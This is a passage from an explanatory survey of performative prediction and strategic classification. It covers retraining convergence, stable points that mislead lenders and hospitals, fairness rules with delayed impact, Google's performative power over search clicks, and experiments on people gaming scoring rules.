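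When ε was small, retraining converged within a few rounds. When it was large, the models kept swinging back and forth. The theorem guaranteed convergence only if ε was below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value that low. At 0.01, a feature with a weight of 1 moves by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

In practice, retraining may converge well outside the guaranteed range. A version that adjusts the model by one small step per round also converged at small values of ε, even though none of the tested values met the condition in its own theorem. The theorem covers the worst possible case, and this lender's data were evidently easier. But the experiment provides little evidence about real borrowers, because the researchers chose the rule for how applicants responded.

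### Responses that take time

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the model the lender currently deploys, not on any it used before. It also assumes that the lender waits for people to finish adapting. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic might adapt to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants could take years to work out how a new model treats them. It may take years more to see who defaults.

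They describe an extension by Brown and colleagues in which the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In one version, the data move only part of the way towards D(θ) in each round. If the coin moves halfway each time, retraining still leads to 0.25, but each round removes 40% of the remaining distance instead of 80%. An organisation whose model barely changed between two rounds might conclude that it had settled, when people were just slow to react.

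A recession or other outside event can also move the stable point, so the lender's model might keep changing even if its feedback loop is well within the safe range.

Deployment takes resources, so the lender must also decide how much data to collect before each update. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare *greedy* deployment, which releases a new model after every small update, with *lazy* deployment, which gathers more data and refines the model before releasing it. Greedy deployment works well when the response is weak, but lazy deployment works better when it is strong. Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases, though it requires more data.

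### Nobody has measured the sensitivity

A lender that doesn't know ε can still retrain, but it can't tell beforehand whether retraining will converge. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Such a record would cover only the deployed models, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. The studies they survey use invented data or, like the simulated lender, add an invented response to a real dataset.

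Measuring sensitivity against the parameters is also odd, because applicants rarely see them. Two models with different parameters can give everyone the same score, and applicants then have no reason to respond differently. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, instead model the data as depending on the predictions. This also makes the strong convexity requirement easier to meet, because squared error is always bowl-shaped as a function of the predictions, even though a neural network's loss is rarely bowl-shaped as a function of its weights.

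In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter limit on how much the data change in response to the model. They measure this change with the chi-squared divergence, which is finite only if every kind of case in the new data was already present in the old data. They show that if the limit uses the earth mover's distance instead, retraining can oscillate forever. For neural networks, they prove only that retraining ends up near a stable model, and how near depends on how flexible the network is.

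They also simulated a lender, using a small neural network and a different response from applicants. The lender rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant takes on the changeable features of a randomly chosen person. The guarantee for networks applies when δ is above about 0.67, and retraining behaved as expected at 0.7 and 0.9. But when δ is 0.7, every applicant has at least a 70% chance of rejection, so the network's prediction can add at most 30 percentage points. The result shows that convexity in the weights isn't essential, though the guarantee covers only a lender whose model has limited influence.

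### Learning from older data

Ordinary retraining uses only the latest round of data. Khorsandi and colleagues instead train on a mixture of rounds. In a setting similar to that of Mofakhami and colleagues, the guarantee for ordinary retraining requires a factor below 1, and averaging the last two rounds raises that limit to about 1.155. In a credit simulation, averaging two rounds nearly halved the change in loss after each early deployment. Averaging more rounds helped further, with diminishing gains.

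Khorsandi and colleagues prove that, under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no mixture of past rounds can guarantee a factor better than half of εβ/γ.

Averaging over past data can make the models settle even when the response jumps. Suppose the organisation in the example that alternated between 1 and 0 always trains on all its past data. If it starts from 0, the next models are 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.429, and they keep closing in on 0.5, the optimum. The outcomes continue to switch between 0 and 1, but each new outcome makes up a smaller share of the data and so moves the model less.

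### Stability without assumptions about people

Farina and Perdomo generalize this example to *no-regret* algorithms. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss, on the same data, of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Training on all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex. Gradient descent, which makes a small correction after each case, has it even when the loss is merely convex.

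If an organisation runs an algorithm that keeps regret low against any sequence of data, and then picks one of the resulting models at random for each case, the mixture is provably approximately stable. On the data the mixture produces, no single model would do better on average by more than the regret per round. The proof is short because the limit on regret holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next case, and people who respond to a model can't be any worse than that opponent. The loss in each round depends partly on chance, but this averages out over many rounds.

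The result requires no limit on sensitivity and allows sudden jumps. It also extends to organisations that influence each other's data. An earlier theorem for this case required the square root of the sum of the squared factors to be below 1. Six lenders with a factor of 0.4 each would just satisfy this condition (0.98), but adding a seventh would violate it (1.06). Farina and Perdomo require only that each lender use a no-regret algorithm. They also prove a similar guarantee for the sequence of models as a whole when responses have memory.

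Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. A single stable model exists under fairly mild conditions, but Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding one is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is sufficiently above 1. This makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary game. Both problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it.

However, the new guarantee only compares the mixture with other models on the data that the mixture produced. A different model, used from the start, might have produced different data and had a much lower loss. Two identical applicants can also get different decisions if the lender happens to draw different models for them.

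### When a sample reacts

Most of this theory concerns whole populations, but an organisation often tests a model on a sample first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model trained on people who have already reacted to its predictions will work for everyone else. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted and the population does the opposite. For example, if a navigation app is tested in San Francisco, drivers there might follow its advice and make its forecasts look accurate, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area avoid the roads it recommends.

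Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error. These limits rise with the share of the sample that reacts and, if the data respond strongly enough, grow exponentially with the number of times the organisation retrains on the same sample. Helping more people in the sample can therefore make it harder to learn about people outside it.

They illustrate this with German employment records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. A job centre might use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training would change the outcomes being predicted. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 people (3%). If those changes were responses to a model, then with 95% confidence the error on the wider population would exceed the error on the sample by at most 0.3. Responses to the model account for 0.29 of this and sampling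 for 0.01.

The error here is the logistic loss, which is 0.69 for a forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance. A gap of 0.3 would therefore be large, but it is a worst case and the true gap may be much smaller. The records contained no historical predictions, so the example illustrates the formula and doesn't measure any real model's effect.

They advise against always deploying the newest model, because the first model, trained before anyone in the sample had reacted, has the tightest guarantee. The later rounds are still useful because they show how many people change after each deployment, which the organisation can use to estimate how the wider population will respond.

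## Can a policy look accurate and still do harm?

A policy that retraining no longer changes is at a stable point, which means it is the best model only for the data it produces. An organisation may mistake this stability for proof that the policy works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

In the coin example, settling at the stable point did little damage. In other cases the damage can be as large as possible.

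### Retraining that ends at the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk. The outcome z equals εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

For example, let θ be the amount a lender lends in a town, from 0 to 1, and let z be the return on each unit lent. The return rises as the lender lends more, because local businesses buy from each other. The lender's income is βθz and its costs are (γ/2)θ². Its loss is costs minus income, so a negative loss is a profit. Suppose β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.8.

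If the lender starts at θ = 1, the return is 0.8 and the profit is 0.3. Taking that return as fixed, the lender calculates that lending only 0.8 would have earned slightly more, 0.32. But when it cuts its lending to 0.8, the return falls to 0.64 and the profit to 0.192. The next year it cuts its lending to 0.64, then to 0.512, and eventually to nothing. This point is stable because there is no return when the lender doesn't lend, so it has no reason to start again. But it earns less there than it would at any other level of lending.

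Once the effect of lending on returns is included, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

In this example, the loss is −0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so lending shrinks to zero if ε is below γ/β. Zero is the worst choice if ε is above γ/(2β). Retraining therefore leads to the worst choice when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which here means between 0.5 and 1. If ε were below 0.5, retraining would still lead to zero, but zero would be the best choice.

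The convergence theorem applies throughout this range, so the lender is guaranteed to reach the worst outcome. The theorem's companion result limits the distance between a stable point and the optimum to 2Lε/γ, but this doesn't rule out that outcome, because the limit here is 1.6 and the range of possible lending is only 1 wide.

Miller and colleagues designed this example to show a failure. Nobody has measured ε for a real lender, so we don't know how often real policies fall in the dangerous range. The lender in the example could discover its mistake only by lending more than its data seemed to justify.

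### Learning and steering

A model can also have a low performative risk and still do harm, because the loss usually measures only how well the model predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model in use and θ a proposed replacement, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

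The equation is true by definition, since Risk(θ, D(φ)) cancels out. The first term is the new model's loss under current conditions, and reducing it is *learning*. The part in square brackets is the change in loss because deploying the new model changes the data, and reducing it is *steering*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that machine learning had studied only learning, although an organisation can lower its loss either way.

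Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south. Borrowers in both areas respond to interest rates in the same way: 5% default at a rate of 6%, 20% default at a rate of 10%, and 40% default at a rate of 20%. The lender now charges everyone 10% and correctly predicts that 20% will default. It then considers using a model that predicts 5% will default in the north and 40% in the south, in which case it would charge 6% in the north and 20% in the south.

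| Predicted defaults (north, south) | Loss on current data | Loss once deployed | Change from steering | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% (current model) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 | 400 |
| 5%, 40% | 0.191 | 0.144 | −0.048 | 450 |
| 5%, 5% | 0.183 | 0.048 | −0.135 | 100 |

The new model is worse than the current one at predicting how borrowers behave now. Once the lender deploys it, the high rate doubles defaults in the south, from 200 to 400, and the low rate cuts them in the north from 200 to 50. The loss falls by a tenth. An analyst who compared the loss before and after would conclude that the model had detected a real difference between the two areas, but the lender created that difference by deploying the model.

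Steering can also help people. The model in the last row predicts few defaults everywhere and sets low rates, and few borrowers then default. Its loss on the current data is almost as high as the harmful model's, so the lender can't easily use those data to choose between them. All three models are stable, because each correctly predicts the defaults that follow from its own rates. The loss doesn't include the lender's profit or the borrowers' hardship.

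The lender could have a financial incentive to choose the harmful kind of steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Martin on "predatory predictions", in which financial incentives favour false positives. For instance, a lender that earns more from expensive loans would gain by overestimating risk.

### A radiotherapy model that withholds treatment from the wrong patients

Hospitals often judge a predictive model by its *AUC* ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags against the share of people without it whom the model flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A model that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks everyone with the outcome above everyone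 without it has an AUC of 1.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which the AUC rises as patients do worse. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and decides to treat only the patients with the best prospects, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who don't benefit and stops treating those who do.

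Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that under the old policy 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survived six months. The model's AUC on these records is 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 patients in the first group still survive, but only 20 in the second group do. The AUC rises to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because 20 more of the patients with a poor predicted outcome have died.

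The patients are invented, but doctors do make decisions like this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile.

### When a higher AUC is bad news

The AUC rises when the model's use pushes the outcomes of the two groups further apart, and falls when it brings them closer together. Whether that is good depends on what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possible cases:

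| What the model predicts | Whom doctors now treat | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome | High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients with good prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome | Patients with good prospects | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

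The radiotherapy model belongs in the last row. A hypothetical example for the first row is a model that identifies patients at high risk of a heart attack so that doctors can give them a new drug. Before the model was used, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients had heart attacks, and the AUC was 0.66. If the drug halves heart attacks in the high-risk group to 15, the AUC drops to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would bring back 15 heart attacks per 100 high-risk patients.

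The table applies only under simple assumptions. Patients differ in one recorded feature with two possible values, such as fast or slow growth. There is one treatment, which each patient either gets or doesn't, and one outcome, which either happens or doesn't. Doctors treated everybody or nobody before the model was introduced, and introducing it doesn't change the mix of patients. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so they can't use the table to interpret their own change in AUC. But the table does show that the same change in AUC can accompany either benefit or harm, so a higher AUC isn't always better.

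When van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of plausible treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. This could happen even when the treatment worked about equally well for both groups. In their setting, a model's accuracy on past records doesn't affect whether its policy does harm.

### Calibration before and after deployment

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often outcomes occur, so that 40% of the people it gives a 40% chance of an outcome have that outcome. The radiotherapy model is not calibrated after deployment, because it still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of them now survive. Checking calibration therefore reveals a change that looks like an improvement when measured by AUC.

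But helpful models also fail the calibration test after deployment. The heart model predicts attacks in 30% of high-risk patients, and thanks to the drug only 15% have one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment hasn't changed any patient's chances. For each group of patients, either the model didn't change the treatment or the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. A hospital that required calibration at both times would therefore reject every model that changed patients' chances, including those that improved them.

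Many researchers recommend updating a model when its performance slips. In the radiotherapy case, this would conceal the harm. The retrained model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would go on denying them treatment. The model would now be calibrated, have a higher AUC than the original and be at a stable point, so later accuracy checks would show no problem.

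Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the American and European medicines regulators on monitoring medical AI after deployment focused mainly on predictive performance. They recommend that hospitals monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, and ideally compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't.

### Patients at low risk because of their treatment

An accurate prediction can also mislead doctors the first time they use it. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because in the past they had often received intensive hospital care and recovered. If doctors had sent them home because of that prediction, more of them would probably have died.

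The model estimated risk *under current care*, meaning the chance of death if doctors kept treating such patients as before. To decide whether to send someone home, a doctor needs the risk *if treated at home*, which is a question about cause and effect. Van Geloven and colleagues find the same problem in QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during the study, so a person may appear to be low-risk partly because similar people in the study took them.

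Adding treatment to the model as another feature doesn't necessarily solve the problem. PREDICT, a model from New Zealand, estimates that one woman who takes blood pressure medication has an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Entering her as not taking it lowers the estimate to 8%. This doesn't mean that stopping would help her, because people who take the medication are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which the model doesn't include.

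An insurer could make the asthma mistake with prior authorization. It might predict recovery after a stroke from past members' records and deny inpatient rehabilitation to patients who are likely to recover well. If earlier patients like them recovered well because they had rehabilitation, the denial is wrong even though the prediction is accurate.

### How equal lending can lower credit scores

Some organisations add a fairness rule to the policy and check that it holds when decisions are made. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens to people afterwards. In the paper's model, a bank lends to applicants whose credit scores are above a cut-off, which can differ between two groups. Repaying the loan raises a borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. The *delayed impact* of a policy on a group is the resulting change in the group's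 average score.

In the simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank needs a chance of at least 80% to break even. A bank that simply maximises profit is therefore more cautious than its borrowers need, and its loans raise each group's average score.

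Suppose that in a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Lending only to the first 20 raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the next 30 as well increases the gain to 12.75 points. But if the bank also lends to 30 of the people with a 40% chance, each of them loses 60 points on average, and the group's average ends up 5.25 points lower than before any lending. As lending expands, the average score rises and then falls, a pattern that Liu and colleagues call the *outcome curve*.

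A rule that requires equal lending rates can push a bank too far along this curve. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank loses less by making some bad loans to that group than by refusing many good customers in the larger one. Another rule, *equal opportunity*, requires the bank to approve the same share in each group of the people who would repay. It is often more cautious, but Liu and colleagues found cases where it does harm and equal lending rates don't. It can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

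A simulation tested the lending rules on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, with the Black group making up 18% of the population. Lending to the same share of each group lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times as much. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not lower it in either case.

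The scores and repayment rates were real, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75 and 150 points, which determine where lending starts to do harm. They also assumed that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged, and they followed the groups for only one round of lending. A loan may be worth having even if it lowers a credit score.

A fairness rule that increases lending to a group is more likely to help if the bank underestimates how well the group repays and so lends it too little. The study does not show that banks should do without fairness rules. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead aim directly for the largest rise in the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related method that makes a model as accurate as possible while requiring its delayed impact to meet set conditions. Both approaches need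 good evidence of how loans affect people later.

### How far can a firm steer people?

The lender in the north–south example could double defaults in the south only because borrowers there accepted its 20% rate. If a competitor had offered them 10%, they could have left. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a firm's ability to change people's outcomes through its predictions and other algorithmic decisions:

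P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over all people u

Here z(u) is what happens to person u now, z_f(u) is what would happen if the firm took action f, and dist is the size of the difference between the two. If the firm's most powerful option were a new scoring model that changed the outcomes of 30 people in every 100, the firm's *performative power* over that yes-or-no outcome would be 0.3. The measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

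Performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering. A firm without it can only learn, just as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. In *Performative Power*'s economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and a firm gains power if it can tailor decisions to individuals. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any power. By this reasoning, insurers should have more power than most lenders, because a patient whose plan refuses an operation usually can't turn to another plan right away.

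Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in online search. Nobody appears to have measured it for a lender or insurer. The European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the case depended partly on how much a result's position affects clicks. The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search pages without Google's involvement. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and users who tested an early version gave no sign of noticing it.

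Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people. Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, a loss of more than two-fifths, and when it was moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On pages with a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data, the boxes, the advertisements and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66%.

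These figures are lower limits on Google's power over clicks, because that power is defined by the most powerful action Google could take, and the researchers tried only a few small ones. However, they recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for search users in general. The Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places, which makes the result more credible.

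Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much of a price-comparison site's traffic Google could redirect by changing its results page. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If the change could divert about 53% of those clicks, Google could redirect roughly 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so every ranking was close to a stable point. If a search engine judged its rankings by clicks, almost any order would seem justified. Still, Google's usual top result drew more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when moved there. Google's ranking therefore reflected what people were looking for, but the top result's clicks greatly overstated how much they preferred it.

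## How do people change their behaviour to get approved?

A lender that sets a cut-off for approval gives applicants a reason to reach it, even if doing so makes them no more likely to repay. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. The decision-maker, called the "Jury", moves first by publishing a rule. The people who face the rule, represented by the "Contestant", then change their features if they value approval more than the money or effort the change takes.

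Let x be a person's original features, y the features she presents, and c(x, y) the cost of going from one to the other. The rule f gives 1 for approval and −1 for rejection. She chooses the y that makes

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible. Going from rejection to approval gains her 2, so she moves to the cheapest approved profile if that costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. Hardt and colleagues judge each decision against her original features, so in their model a change never makes anyone more deserving. The decision-maker chooses the rule knowing how people will respond, which makes strategic classification a special case of performative prediction, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

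### Who pays for a stricter cut-off

Suppose approval is worth 5 to each applicant, and each 10 points of credit score cost 1 to gain. An applicant will then raise her score by up to 50 points if she needs to. The lender wants to approve people whose original score is at least 600. If it publishes a cut-off of 600, it approves everyone who starts at 550 or above, because those between 550 and 600 raise their scores to meet it. If it publishes a cut-off of 650, only people who start at 600 or above will meet it. This screens out unqualified applicants, but qualified applicants who start between 600 and 650 have to spend up to 5 each to be approved.

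If a second group faces double the costs, perhaps because its members have less spare cash to pay down balances, they can raise their scores by only 25 points. With the cut-off at 650, the lender turns away qualified members of this group who start below 625.

The table assumes that each group has 100 people in every 25-point band of scores.

| Cut-off | Unqualified approved, ordinary costs | Unqualified approved, double costs | Qualified refused, double costs | Total spent by qualified people |
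|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 375 |
| 650 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 750 |

With a cutoff of 625, the lender approves 100 unqualified people who can easily raise their scores. A cutoff of 650 prevents those bad loans, but the lender then refuses 100 qualified people who can't easily raise theirs. If a bad loan costs the lender more than a lost customer, it will choose 650.

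Milli and colleagues (2019) call the expense that qualified people bear the *social burden*. They showed that a decision-maker who becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming increases this burden. Hu and colleagues (2019) studied groups that face unequal costs and found the same pattern of mistakes as in the table. They also found that subsidising the disadvantaged group can backfire, because the decision-maker may respond with a stricter rule that leaves even that group worse off.

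The lender could avoid the expense by giving up the sharp cut-off. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers rules that approve people with some probability. Suppose the chance of approval rises steadily from 0% at a score of 575 to 100% at 625. Ten extra points then raise the chance by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth 1 to the applicant and costs at least 1, so nobody gains by raising their score. The lender can still expect 100 mistakes, but they fall equally on the two groups, and applicants spend nothing. The drawback is that one person with a score of 600 may get a loan while another with the same score does not.

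The lender in this example has only one number to choose. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem stays manageable with many features if costs are *separable*, meaning that a move costs the price of the new profile minus the value of the old one. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 to impress a school pays for 50 books. Everyone the school rejects then aims for the same cheapest approved profile, so the school is in effect choosing a single cut-off on price. For costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case.

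### Gaming and improvement

An applicant who pays off a debt may raise her score and also become more likely to repay. If so, the lender should want her to do this. Suppose everyone who climbs from the 550s to 600 becomes as reliable as the people already there. The cut-off of 600 then produces no mistakes, and raising it to 650 would do harm, because people below 600 would give up instead of improving.

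Kleinberg and Raghavan studied when a decision-maker can get people to put their effort into improvement. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 marks to a pupil's exam and 2 to her homework, while an hour of copying adds 6 to her homework and nothing to her exam. If the school weights exam and homework equally, an hour of study adds 2.5 to her final mark and an hour of copying adds 3, so she copies. If the exam counts for 60%, study adds 2.6 and copying 2.4, so she studies. But if copying raised both marks by more than studying did, no weighting would help. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever any reasonable rule can encourage the desired effort, a weighted sum can too.

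The school in this example knows what studying does, but a lender usually doesn't know whether changing a feature would affect repayment. Its records might show that people with low card balances default less often. Paying down a card may prevent defaults by leaving room to borrow in an emergency. Or careful people may both keep low balances and repay their loans, in which case an applicant who clears her card for a month before applying is no safer than before. Both explanations fit the records. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) proved that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal problem of this kind. A more accurate prediction model doesn't solve it, because the lender needs to know what happens when people change their behaviour.

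Prior authorization has the same ambiguity. If doctors learn that an insurer approves back scans only after six weeks of physiotherapy, some will send patients to physiotherapy, which may cure them. Others will call the stretches a patient has already tried "physiotherapy". In both cases, the insurer sees more requests that meet its criteria.

### An experiment with smartphones in Kenya

People sometimes change their behaviour in response to the rules for government benefits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to understate ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. It also cites a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for programme eligibility and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national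 health and social security budget.

Their own experiment tested whether a decision-maker can anticipate such responses. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded phone use, including calls, texts and battery level, but not the content of messages. The app imitated the digital lenders that score Kenyan borrowers on phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the participant had a high income.

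The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour, by offering randomly chosen payments for single actions, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report that the number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. They assume that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs ½κd². If the rule pays β for each action, the best change is then

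d = β/κ

For sent texts, κ was 0.035. A standard model found that people with high incomes sent fewer texts, so its rule deducted 0.395 cents for each one, which gives a typical person reason to send about 11 fewer a week. If everyone sent 11 fewer, the researchers could correct for this by changing all payments by the same amount. But people differ in how easily they can game a rule (about twofold between the 10th and 90th percentiles), so their responses add noise to the prediction. The researchers' "strategy-robust" rule deducts only 0.107 cents per text, which would lead a typical person to send about three fewer, and relies more on behaviours that are harder to change.

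In the final stage of the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard or a robust rule, and either told them only the target or showed them the whole rule. The paper's appendix gives an example of what participants saw: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants could also move sliders to see how different behaviour would change their pay. The table shows the typical gap, across all the targets, between what the rule paid people and what they should have been paid given their real characteristics.

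| Rule | Participants told only the target | Participants shown the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If a company instead replaced a secret standard rule with a public robust one, error would rise by only 9.3%. When participants could see the rule, the robust version's advantage was statistically significant across all targets combined, but not for income alone.

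This is good evidence that people respond to a published rule and that a decision-maker can partly plan for it. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a real lender. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The stakes were a few dollars a week, and by design all the responses were gaming, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer.

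The usual alternative is to keep a standard rule and retrain it as people adapt. In simulations, this did almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, but then it got worse. For intelligence, the retrained rule ended up worse than one that was never retrained.

### When people don't know the rule

The basic model assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. In Björkegren and colleagues' study in Kenya, participants who knew only the target often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. The study estimated the effect of each challenge on each behaviour in the rule. When participants couldn't see the rule, only 38.5% of these effects were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. People trying to look rich without knowing the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, which lowered their predicted income, though the estimates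 for calls and texts are imprecise.

Secrecy kept the standard rule's error lower in Kenya, but it can also badly hurt the decision-maker. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines a firm that hides its rule and assumes people will guess it more or less correctly. It shows that small errors in the guess can make the firm's own error very large. In the credit example, suppose the real cut-off is 650 but applicants believe it is 640. Those between 590 and 640 make the effort to reach 640, those between 640 and 650 see no need to raise their scores, and the lender refuses them all. The 10-point mistake shuts out every qualified applicant who started below 650, most of whom raised their scores for nothing.

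Some people also don't respond to a rule they can see. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) warns that rules designed for perfectly strategic people can do great harm when people behave differently. Suppose 70% of the group with ordinary costs never adjust their scores. With a cut-off of 650, the lender refuses 140 of the 200 qualified people who score between 600 and 650, because those 140 don't try to raise their scores. With a cut-off of 600, it would have approved only 60 unqualified people. The stricter rule makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of the applicants game it.

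Hardt and colleagues doubt that a firm can keep its rule secret for long, because outsiders can often work it out from the firm's decisions. Some applicants may then know the rule, some may have guessed wrong and some may not be trying, and the best cut-off depends on how many are in each group.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A strategic response can be useful to the decision-maker if it is easier for qualified people than for others. The economist Michael Spence described this as *signalling* in 1973. Employers may value a tailored cover letter because able and interested workers find it easier to write. Language models let anyone produce one with almost no effort. In the credit example, if the cost of 10 points fell from 1 to 0.1, an applicant could gain 500 points, and almost any cut-off would be useless.

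Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 lower price, in a market where prices ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would finish the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

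In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the same website's launch of an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. The data cover 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Workers who gained access sent more tailored letters than other workers, and the weakest writers improved most. The chance of hearing back from an employer rose by about 5% for workers with access, compared with other workers, but that estimate is fragile.

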